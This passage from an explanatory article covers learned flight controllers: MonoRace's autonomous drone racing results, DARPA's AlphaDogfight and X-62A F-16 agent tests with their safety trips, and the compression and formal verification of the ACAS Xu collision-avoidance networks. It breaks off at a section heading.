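| 1 | Quarter-final | MonoRace (M17) | 17.18 s | Vicent (human) | none |
| 2 | Quarter-final | Platonair (human) | 26.01 s | not listed | none |
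| 3 | Quarter-final | Killian (human) | 24.07 s | KAIST (AI) | none |
| 4 | Quarter-final | Yuki (human) | 23.06 s | Fly for Future (AI) | none |
| 5 | Semi-final | Yuki (human) | 20.74 s | Platonair (human) | none |
| 6 | Semi-final | MonoRace (M16) | 16.59 s | Killian (human) | none |
| 7 | Runner-up | Platonair (human) | 19.14 s | Killian (human) | 19.71 s |
| 8 | Final | MonoRace (M16) | none | Yuki (human) | none |

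Only one heat had recorded times for both competitors, and both were human, so MonoRace never beat a human's recorded time within a heat. Across heats, it was still clearly faster. Its two recorded times were 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. The humans may have been capable of faster times, since a pilot who has already won a heat doesn't need to hurry, and one who is falling behind has a strong reason to take risks.

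Neither the organiser's account nor the Delft team's explains how the final was decided. The published table marks both sides with a cross instead of a finishing time, which seems to conflict with Delft team member Robin Ferede's statement to ESA that "our drone crossed the finish line first". The timing system may have failed, or the judges may have compared how far each drone got. All the sources agree that MonoRace won the tournament.

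### Fast networks, safe networks and small samples

M23 completed 38 of its 43 flights (88.4 percent), and M17 completed five of seven (71 percent). Bahnam and colleagues see a clear trade-off between speed and robustness across their networks, and the difference between these two rates could be read as a measure of it.

The samples are too small to establish either network's success rate precisely. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with the observed result. It runs from about 75 to 96 percent for M23 and from about 29 to 96 percent for M17. A network with a true success rate of 29 percent would still finish five or more flights out of seven about once in 40 sets of seven flights. The counts also don't establish that M17 was less reliable than M23. The two networks had seven failures in 50 flights. If they were equally reliable,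 chance alone would put two or more of those failures among M17's seven flights about a quarter of the time.

These intervals also assume that every flight was an equal, independent trial of the same system, but the team was repairing drones and changing software throughout. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of M23's mishaps to development or hardware problems, so the network's own success rate may be higher than 88 percent. Even a perfect record over M23's 43 flights would show little, because supporting a claim of 99 percent success takes about 300 flights in a row without a failure. Those 43 flights amount to roughly 16 minutes of racing, whereas aviation regulators count catastrophic airliner failures per billion flight hours.

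The cause of M17's two crashes is better evidence for the trade-off than the success rates are. Both happened because its accelerometer saturated. The network could command a thrust of seven times the drone's weight, and structural vibration and sensor noise added enough to push the readings past the sensor's limit of 16 g, mostly in the split-S. A saturated accelerometer puts out erratic values rather than holding at 16 g, and these made the Kalman filter's position estimate badly wrong. The network then steered correctly for the estimated position, but not for the drone's actual position.

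The team tried to correct this by comparing the measured acceleration with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone. When the two differed by more than 22 m/s², the filter used the prediction and relied more heavily on the camera. M17 finished two of four flights before this change and three of three afterwards. Three successes are compatible with a true completion rate as low as 29 percent, but the team also replayed the log of a crash and found that the corrected filter accurately tracked the drone's path into the gate. The replay is stronger evidence for the explanation than the three flights are.

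The network contributed to this sensor fault. It had trained with perfect knowledge of its state, so nothing in its reward discouraged manoeuvres that the accelerometer could not measure properly. A slower network on the same drone would have caused the fault less often. The controller and the estimator each worked as designed within their own limits, but the drone crashed because the controller pushed the estimator outside its limits.

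Camera faults were a second hazard unrelated to the network's weights. Long camera cables bent under high thrust and picked up electrical interference, which corrupted 8 to 75 percent of the images on ten recorded flights. MonoRace finished the course with half its images corrupted. On the worst flight it covered more than 25 metres without a valid image and got through one gate before hitting the next.

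Simulation predicted lap times well but not crash rates. The team flew each network 100 times in simulation with parameters varied by 30 percent, and the average times closely matched those on the real track. Lap time depends mainly on thrust, drag and motor response, and the simulator modelled all three. But it left out errors in vision-based position estimates, which caused some of the real crashes, so all the networks, fast and slow, succeeded in about 90 percent of simulated runs. The simulated success rates therefore gave no reason to prefer M23 to M17.

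### What removing the inner loop contributed

MonoRace's speed does not show how much direct motor control helps. MonoRace and Swift flew different drones with different cameras on different tracks, and a longer hall alone allows a higher top speed. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entrant in Abu Dhabi, which had separate planning and control modules. That system reached 43.2 km/h in the time trial that MonoRace won, but it also differed from MonoRace in almost every other part. Bahnam and colleagues did not race a version of their own network with an inner loop for comparison.

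In theory, direct motor control should bring some gain, because an inner loop works well while the motors have thrust to spare but becomes unpredictable when they do not. Suppose a drone is flying with all motors at 90 percent and the network commands a roll that needs the left pair at 110 percent and the right pair at 70. The left pair can give only 100. If the software clips the command, the drone gets three-quarters of the roll and loses some thrust. If the software lowers both sides by ten points, to 100 and 60, the drone gets the full roll but loses more thrust. A network above the inner loop is limited to whichever rule the programmer chose, while one that commands the motors can trade roll against thrust differently at every gate. The X-15 had a version of this problem when pitch commands used up the movement that the tail surfaces needed for roll.

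A network that sends commands to an inner-loop controller can keep some thrust in reserve, but this slows the drone. Direct motor control removes the need for that reserve. It also lets MonoRace change a motor command from zero to full in a single 2-millisecond step.

Measurements on a single drone show a much smaller gain than the theory suggests. Even in a perfectly matched simulator, the Zurich group's single-rotor network flew only 3 centimetres closer to its path than the rate network. In *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues (2024) measured racing time instead of path error. They trained one network to command the motors directly and another to command thrust and rotation rates through a modern inner loop. The direct network was 1.39 seconds faster in simulation but only 0.17 seconds faster in real flight. It also had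 a mechanism that compensated in flight for errors in the modelled forces, so even the 0.17 seconds is not entirely due to the choice of layer.

The advantage is lost largely because the network has to be robust. An inner loop compensates for much of the error in the simulator's model of the motors and propellers. Without that loop, the network has to handle those errors by itself, which it learns to do through domain randomization. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this by training direct-to-motor networks with parameters varied by 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent. The network trained with no variation failed on the real drone. More variation made the networks more robust but slower, because a controller that must work with both weak and strong motors cannot make full use of the strong ones.

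M16, the fastest of the family, fits this pattern. In training, the team limited the variation in its maximum motor speed to 15 percent, compared with 33 percent for M17 and 40 percent for M23. M16 also had a different reward and different starting positions, so the narrower range may explain only part of its speed.

Direct control also removes a point where engineers can check and limit the controller. On a drone with an inner loop, they can test the response to a rotation command by itself and cap the commanded rates in a line of code. MonoRace's network produces no such intermediate command. The fail-safes that Bahnam and colleagues describe protect the position estimate from bad images and bad accelerations, but they do not check whether the motor commands are sensible. This is a reasonable trade-off for a one-kilogram drone in a race hall, where a crash means a repair, but a larger vehicle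 would need a much larger gain than 0.17 seconds to justify it.

### Learned control against optimal control

The gain from learning is easier to demonstrate than the gain from direct motor control. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with optimal control, a family of methods that compute the best commands from equations of motion, and found that the learned controller performed better. It reached 108 km/h and raced three professional pilots while commanding thrust and rotation rates through a conventional inner loop. A drone with an inner loop can therefore fly at MonoRace's speeds, at least if it is powerful and flies in an instrumented hall.

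In the Zurich group's earlier test, a conventional predictive controller followed its path more accurately than any learned one. That finding is consistent with this result, because the earlier test scored each controller on how closely it followed a path it was given, while a race is scored only on time.

Song and colleagues attribute the result to this difference in goals, not to reinforcement learning being better at optimising. An optimal-control system for racing usually plans the fastest path through the gates and then tracks it. If a gust pushes the drone half a metre off that path, the tracker steers back to it, even though the fastest route to the next gate now starts from the drone's new position. A learned controller has no planned path to return to. It was trained with a reward for progress, so it heads for the gate from wherever it is.

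Optimal control can adopt a similar goal. Model predictive contouring control, for example, maximises progress along the centre line of the track. *Race to Recovery* (2026), on controlling cars at the limit of grip, notes that the first learned controller to set superhuman lap times in the racing simulator Gran Turismo had nearly the same objective. The paper concludes from evidence on drones and cars that reinforcement learning now outperforms predictive control at the limit of handling. This conclusion is based on racing and drifting, where speed matters most and crashes have minor consequences.

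The history of guidance-and-control networks partly supports Song and colleagues' explanation. Networks that copied optimal solutions crashed real drones, whereas networks trained by trial and error flew them. But the Delft group also introduced wide variation of the drone's parameters over the same period, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the change of objective.

Learned controllers also need far less computation. In *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an early network took about 7 microseconds to compute its commands, against about 1,000 for a linear predictive controller. In the same paper, a simulated drone was started 100 times in random orientations, including upside down. It hit the ground in 4 percent of the attempts with the learned controller and 71 percent with the predictive one. This comparison is less fair than the one on computing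 time, because a linear controller uses equations that hold near level flight, and many of the starts were outside the conditions it was built for.

### A known track and no traffic

MonoRace was prepared in advance for the course it flew. Its state estimator relies on stored gate positions, and its network was trained in a simulation of that course, although Live Science writes that the drone flew without a preloaded map. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that the vision software depends on the gates being rectangular. A human pilot can fly through a gate of a new shape without training for it.

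Even on a known course, the network had to handle aerodynamic forces that its simulator modeled poorly. On the fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes went beyond the 30 percent range that the team used for testing, but the drone stayed under control. The camera mount was flexible, so the camera's angle changed after every crash, and the team had to work out the new angle from the next flight's images. The race was a severe test of estimation and low-level control, but it barely tested choosing a route or dealing with unexpected events.

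That limit mattered at the same event, in a race between four autonomous drones. MonoRace took off first and was soon fast enough to lap the others, but it could not detect other drones. It flew into one and finished third. Better motor control could not have prevented the collision, and higher speed made it more likely.

The next season showed that other drones also disturb the lower layers. The league held its second championship on 21 and 22 January 2026. According to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), which carries the organiser's press release, TII Racing, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds. The Delft team came second with 12.832 seconds. These are described as single-lap times, so they are not directly comparable with the two-lap times of 2025. Delft won the main multi-drone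 race, in which it had crashed the year before.

In the contest with humans, TII Racing's drone lost by five heats to four to MinChan Kim, a South Korean world champion. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reports that Kim often let the drone lead the early heats, flew clean lines and waited for it to crash. In the last heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Its four wins in nine are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 14 to 79 percent, so the score does not show which is better. How Kim won is more informative. He was slower and steadier, and he could recover from a knock in flight. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, said this ability to recover was the difference between them.

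Kim said that he sometimes hit "really dirty air" from the drone ahead and had to calm himself. Such turbulence changes the forces on a drone in ways that a learned controller's training may not have covered, and Al Shehhi said that disturbances from a nearby drone can also affect the sensors until the drone loses control. In a four-drone race at the event, two drones clipped gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course, and one finished. TII's engineers had trained their models with disturbances, but Al Shehhi said that "you only discover the problems after the flight." *On Your Own* (Bosello et al., 2025) describes an autonomous drone that flew at a professional pilot's level without external tracking, but still lists safe racing between humans and robots among the open problems.

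## F-16s flown by learned agents

American test pilots have let learned controllers fly full-size fighters, while staying on board to switch them off if necessary. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started with simulated dogfights, in which two aircraft at close range each try to point their gun at the other. By July 2026, learned controllers, which their developers call agents, were flying converted F-16s from the ordinary fleet. Like Swift, the Zurich racing drone, these agents gave commands to a conventional inner loop, which moved the control surfaces. Unlike the drone races, the Air Force's real dogfights have no published results.

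### The simulated dogfights of 2020

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) aimed to build pilots' trust in automated combat and began with a simulated contest. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the arena on JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. Eight teams entered, from small companies to Lockheed Martin. In the final on 20 August 2020, Falco, an agent from the small company Heron Systems, fought an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign Banger. Falco won 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL.

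Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain the scoring. They built the runner-up at Lockheed Martin. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within about one degree of its nose. At 3,000 feet, one degree is 52 feet, roughly the length of an F-16. Damage per second was

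D = (3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance in feet, so a target 500 feet away took damage five times as fast as one 2,500 feet away. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet.

An untrained agent almost never gets its nose within a degree of a moving target, so it would have learned very little from a reward for damage alone. Pope and colleagues added rewards for closing in from behind and penalties for being in front of the opponent's gun. The penalty for flying low was 2 points at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at the 1,000-foot floor. They trained one network to hold a position behind the opponent, two to shoot, and a fourth to choose ten times a second which of the three would fly. Unlike the first network, the two shooting networks had no penalty for getting too close, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

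Falco also attacked from the front. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron trained it for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents, and it won by turning hard from the start to get high-angle shots. The simulation suited this tactic because it gave Falco the exact position and motion of both aircraft and left out the Air Force training rules that forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit the angle of gun attacks. Both sides routinely broke these rules. Banger said the rules had given him habits, such as not flying where he might hit something, and that "the AI would exploit that."

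Other conditions favoured Banger. He fought from a chair with a virtual-reality headset, so he felt no g-forces. He could also change tactics between rounds, while the agents could not learn during the event. In the fifth round he took the fight down to the minimum altitude. Heron's earlier agents had dropped below that altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, but Falco stayed above it.

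The match lasted about ten minutes against a single pilot, and five wins out of five are compatible with a true win rate as low as 48 percent. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because the runner-up had also beaten a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school 5–0. The commentator Justin Mock concluded that "in this limited area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works" (Breaking Defense, 2020).

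Pope and colleagues also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different types of graphics processor. The outputs differed by around 0.000001, but at 50 commands a second these differences built up until the simulated F-16 was on a different path, and some wins became losses. Engineers who test a frozen network on one processor therefore can't assume that it will fly identically on another. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, so they trained the networks with inputs cut to six decimal places and outputs cut to two, which would usually remove such tiny differences.

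### Which commands the agents gave

The agents in the contest used a pilot's controls. Pope and colleagues list aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle inputs to the F-16's flight-control system. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that the agents that later flew in ACE also controlled the stick, rudder and throttle.

The F-16 is a fly-by-wire aircraft. Its airframe is deliberately unstable to make it more manoeuvrable, so it would not return to steady flight after a disturbance without corrections from the flight-control computer. Search, an Air Force test pilot, repeats the saying that an F-16 pilot only makes a "request" to this computer. He also cites earlier work indicating that an agent is unlikely to succeed if it moves the control surfaces directly.

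The ACE agents flew on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force can program to imitate the handling of other aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), about a safety filter tested on the X-62A, describes the chain of commands below the filter. The filter issues a roll rate and a load factor, which is lift divided by weight, or the "g" that a pilot feels. A module called SACS (System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation) converts the load factor into a pitch rate. Lower layers then work out the positions of the elevator, ailerons and rudder. For a pull-up with the wings level, the physics of the conversion is roughly

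q = g(n − 1) / V

where q is the pitch rate in radians per second, n the load factor, g the acceleration of gravity and V the speed. At 250 m/s, a 5 g pull-up needs a pitch rate of about 9 degrees a second.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a learned controller that commands load factor, roll rate and engine power in a simulated X-62A. These commands are at nearly the same level of control as Search's stick and throttle, because the X-62A converts a pilot's stick movements into pitch-rate and roll-rate commands.

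At this layer, an agent makes most of the decisions in a dogfight, including which way to turn, how hard to pull, how fast to fly and how close to pass, but it doesn't keep the airframe stable. The ACE agents didn't have to find their opponent. According to Search, they received the other aircraft's state as data, perhaps fewer than 100 numbers. In real combat, a fighter's sensors can produce megabits a second, with false alarms and dropouts.

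As with the racing drones, the inner loop makes it easier to move an agent from the simulator to a real aircraft, but it can't stop the agent from steering into another aircraft.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

The agents that won in simulation had not learned to avoid overloading the aircraft. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, as saying that the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane." The teams added structural limits before the live flights. The early agents also had not trained with combat training rules, according to Defense News.

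Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, describes the tests an agent had to pass before it flew. In simulation, it had to shoot down its opponent in more than 90 percent of offensive fights and die in fewer than 10 percent of defensive ones. The company also measured how smoothly it flew and how efficiently it used g. Next came tests on real aircraft hardware, and only then a supervised flight. In the air, "knock-it-off" criteria set the conditions for stopping a fight, including a minimum altitude and a minimum distance between aircraft. These limits were much stricter than the ones in the 2020 contest:

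| | AlphaDogfight simulation | X-62A flights |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest altitude | 1,000 feet | 10,000 feet |
| Minimum separation | none enforced | 1,000 feet |
| Structural limits | no rules for the agent | added before flight |
| Opponent's position | supplied exactly | supplied as data |
| Result against human pilots | 5–0 to Falco | not published |

The X-62A had its own protection, a form of run-time assurance that did not depend on the agent's training. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 but left the trips unchanged. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School and a safety pilot for ACE,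 called the agents "completely unproven robots". Because he trusted the trips, he nevertheless called every test low-risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

The trips also made testing faster. ACE had planned to fly its agents on small unmanned aircraft first, but Hefron, quoted in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), said the X-62A let the programme skip this phase and save a year or more. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, a team could fly an agent, change it and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. If engineers had relied on reviewing each network for safety, they would have had to repeat the review after every change.

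The first flights took place in December 2022, when Shield AI, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory each flew agents against simulated opponents. Hefron reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. Shield AI gives an example from early test flights, when pilots complained that its agent closed in too fast for a gun shot. They suggested limiting closing speed according to distance, and engineers added this constraint to the training. The company reports that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures.

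### Twenty-one flights and an unpublished score

In September 2023, the X-62A flew for two weeks against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to attacks in which the two aircraft flew nose to nose. According to the Air Force (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*), the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, and during the dogfights the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent.

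Accounts differ on what the 21 flights included. Air & Space Forces Magazine says they all took place before the dogfights, while Defense News counts 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023. Kohler's wording fits the Defense News version, which is more likely to be right because it comes from the Air Force's own account as well as a news report. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights in December 2022, but those included agents from a separate programme for long-range combat. It is therefore impossible to tell from the total how many flights were dogfights against a human pilot.

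The team changed an average of about 4,800 lines of software per flight, and the pilots switched between agents in the air to compare them. The 21 flights therefore did not test a single finished controller, and even 21 trials of one would be far too few to establish a low failure rate.

The speed figures also conflict. Kohler gives 1,200 miles per hour for the nose-to-nose passes, while Air & Space Forces Magazine gives Mach 2, which is about 1,400 miles per hour at 20,000 feet. Most plausibly, 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed of two aircraft each flying at about 600. Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI*, a Vietnamese news report, calls it a combined speed but gives no evidence. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the X-62A, with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall on board, flew at more than 550 miles per hour while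 pursuing another jet in May 2024.

Turning performance also supports the lower speed. The radius of a level turn is V² / (g√(n² − 1)), where V is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and n is the load factor, so doubling the speed at the same load factor makes the turn four times as wide. At 7 g, the radius is about 1.1 kilometres at 600 miles per hour and 4.2 kilometres at 1,200. A pilot trying to get behind an opponent at close range therefore has little reason to fly at the higher speed.

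Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. If they were on a collision course, they would cover 440 feet of that in the quarter-second a safety pilot took to react. An instant 5 g turn would then move the pilot's aircraft only about 65 feet sideways before they met. The 1,000-foot minimum, the gradual build-up and the planned geometry of each pass therefore gave more protection against a collision than the disengage switch did.

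The absence of takeovers is encouraging, but the automatic trips were separate from the safety pilots' switch, and neither Kohler nor Defense News reports how many trips there were. A flight in which a trip fired could still count as one without a takeover. The number of trips per hour, and the limit that set off each one, would be a much better measure of how well the agents behaved.

The largest gap in the public record is who won, which Hefron declined to say, citing classification. He told Defense News that the flights were meant to show that the agents could be tested safely in air combat. The flights support that claim, at least for an aircraft with the X-62A's protections, but they give the public no evidence that an agent outfought a human pilot in the air. The 5–0 score doesn't provide that evidence either, because it came from different agents in a simulation without separation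 rules or structural limits. Even a published score would mean little without the starting position for each fight, the rules both sides followed and the agent that was flying.

Kohler also calls ACE the first use of "machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems". The claim depends on the word "autonomy", because neural networks had already corrected flight-control commands on NASA's F-15B in 2006, while a human pilot chose the manoeuvres.

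### Missile evasion and an unexpected turn

Have Remy, a later project on the X-62A, tested how well a training method carried over from simulation to flight. In 2025, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin developed agents to evade missiles, according to Aerospace America. Lockheed trained dozens of these agents in simplified simulations, using domain randomization to prepare them for the real aircraft.

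The best agents moved from low- to medium- to high-fidelity simulators. More accurate simulators are slower and more expensive, so it makes sense to use the crude ones for mass training and the accurate ones for selection. At the last simulated stage, students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in flight. At least five agents then flew on about six flights in autumn 2025. The Aviationist quotes Lockheed's figure of over 100 test points (short trials), or roughly 17 per flight.

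The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew until it evaded the simulated missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety parameter. The crew then took back control. The accounts give no figure for how often a trial ended because the aircraft exceeded a safety parameter.

Most of the agent's manoeuvres looked familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, described an unfamiliar one. A pilot would normally turn left by banking left and pulling, but the agent banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats under negative g, and then it dived.

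The manoeuvre makes sense physically. If φ is the angle of bank to the right and n the load factor, the aircraft accelerates sideways at ng·sin φ and vertically at ng·cos φ − g. If it banks 60 degrees right and pushes to −1 g, it accelerates left at 0.87 g and down at 1.5 g. A pilot could get the same acceleration by rolling 120 degrees left and pulling 1 g, but this takes twice as much roll. A pilot would still usually prefer to pull, because people tolerate negative g poorly and an F-16 can pull much harder than it can push. If an agent's reward depended only on the missile, its training would not take the crew's comfort into account.

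Such a manoeuvre could be useful if it surprises an enemy and escapes a missile that a conventional turn would not. But the Have Remy flights could not establish this, because the missile was simulated even when the aircraft was real. The flights could reveal errors in the model of the aircraft, but if the agent had learned to exploit an error in the missile model, the manoeuvre would have worked just as well in the live test.

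It also matters whether the agent had made the same turn in the high-fidelity simulator, but Aerospace America's account does not report this. If it had, the turn surprised only the crew, and the transfer to the real aircraft worked as intended. If it had not, the agent was responding to some difference between the aircraft and the simulator, which engineers would need to identify. Lockheed says the project also tried out algorithms that make the right comparison, monitoring how closely an agent's flight matches its simulated performance.

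Until such a comparison is available, an unfamiliar manoeuvre is better treated as a warning than as evidence of skill. Unfamiliar manoeuvres also make the safety pilot's job harder. A pilot often recognises a failure because the aircraft does something unexpected, but this clue is less useful if the agent regularly does unexpected things when working correctly. The pilot may then take over too often or too late.

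The participants stressed that they were not measuring how many missiles the agents avoided, because some scenarios were impossible to survive. They all judged that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight. However, they ran the project themselves, and the public accounts include no comparison of simulated and real performance that an outsider could check.

### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

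The X-62A's next tests addressed one of Search's criticisms, that its agents were given their opponent's position instead of having to work it out from sensor data. In April 2026, a project called Have Heat gave an agent data from an infrared sensor pod tracking a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the agent flew 27 intercepts over eight flights. The company does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. An intercept, which means flying into a suitable position relative to a target, is a simpler task than a dogfight. A parallel project tested stronger safety rules to keep agents within limits set by the user, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

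There is only one X-62A, and the Air Force wants to test agents on more aircraft. Its VENOM programme (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) fits standard F-16s with a kit that connects an agent to the flight controls and mission systems. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) dates the first flights of the modified aircraft to June 2026, after ground tests and simulations that began in 2024. The June flights checked that the aircraft itself worked safely, and an agent first took control in July.

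DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that the kit had automated the controls and sensors "without changing the jet's core software". This suggests that the F-16's existing flight-control computer still keeps the aircraft stable and moves its control surfaces, as it does for a pilot. The announcement does not list the agent's commands, so it is unclear whether the agent supplies stick and throttle inputs or higher-level commands, such as a heading. Leaving the core software unchanged lets engineers keep relying on code that thousands of F-16 flights have already tested.

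A VENOM pilot can switch between manual control and the agent at any time. But the announcement mentions no equivalent of the X-62A's automatic trips, which Gray gave as his reason for calling his tests low-risk. If the VENOM aircraft lack them, the pilot would have to notice a problem and act, which takes longer than an automatic trip. The X-62A's flights would then be only partial evidence that VENOM flights are safe, even with the same agent. Air Force Materiel Command describes the two as complementary, with the X-62A as a developmental "sandbox" and VENOM for tests in operational environments.

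DARPA plans to use the VENOM aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which covers fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. Agents in these fights would have to handle uncertain sensor data and coordinate with other aircraft, which the 2023 dogfights did not require. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School during those dogfights and later managed AIR, said in the July announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat agents perform and how far people can trust them.

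## Collision-avoidance networks and the limits of formal proof

The racing drones and the F-16 agents made too few flights to rule out rare failures. Formal verification can instead prove that a property holds for every input in some range. A common test case is a set of small neural networks made for ACAS Xu, a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from other traffic. In 2017, researchers proved several properties of these networks. In 2022, two other researchers showed that an aircraft following the networks' advice could still come dangerously close to another aircraft, even with perfect sensors and steering.

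### Compressing a table of advice

Regulators require large airliners to carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu recommends a turn, which the pilot or autopilot carries out.

The engineers behind ACAS Xu did not write rules for when to turn. They used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to score each possible piece of advice in each situation, balancing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The result was a table of scores. Seven quantities describe a situation:

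- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two are no longer separated vertically
- the previous advice

For each situation, the table has a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees a second), and strong left and strong right (turns of 3 degrees a second).

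Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the table of collision-avoidance advice originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it out by a factor of 180, but it still covered 120 million situations and needed more than 2 gigabytes. Modern computers can hold that easily, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. The team wanted something that would run on older certified equipment, and judged that anything under 120 megabytes would do. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than 6 percent of situations, while a neural network needed only 2.4 megabytes.

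The network learned to reproduce the table's scores, but small errors could still change the advice, because the best and second-best advisories often score almost the same. With an ordinary squared-error penalty, the network matched the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or the others look better, which raised agreement to 90 to 94 percent. In simulations of millions of encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one operational measure. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's scores varying smoothly between situations, whereas the table has to use the nearest stored situation.

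To speed up each calculation, the engineers also replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the vertical time. Each network therefore needs only the five remaining inputs. Each has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,300 trained weights, so the whole set has roughly 600,000 weights.

### Proving properties of a network

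These networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If we know which ReLUs are on (positive) and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check exactly. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one at a time.

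*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these combinations. It searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, and proves the property by showing that none exists. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables that may temporarily be inconsistent. The program repairs these inconsistencies as it goes. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a ReLU on and one with it off, only after repairing that ReLU five times. Each split also narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, so splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

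They tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some on most of the 45 networks and some on just one:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
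| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | both hold | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | fails | 11 hours |
| Three more properties about consistent advice | 1 each | all hold | 83 hours |

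The times add up to about ten days of computing, not counting the attempts that timed out. Reluplex was still a large advance. It answered each of eight simpler questions in at most 93 seconds, while the best of five existing solvers answered three of them within four hours.

One of the two failed properties failed only once, after "weak left". This was a real disagreement with the original table, which simulations had also shown, and the engineers planned to retrain that network. The other property's 35 failures were acceptable because the property itself was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn advisory they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even for a distant intruder.

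Reluplex's proofs could be wrong because it uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues write that their checks on rounding errors increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee that they are correct. They also prove that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so with every known method, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with network size.

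### Checking the network together with the aircraft

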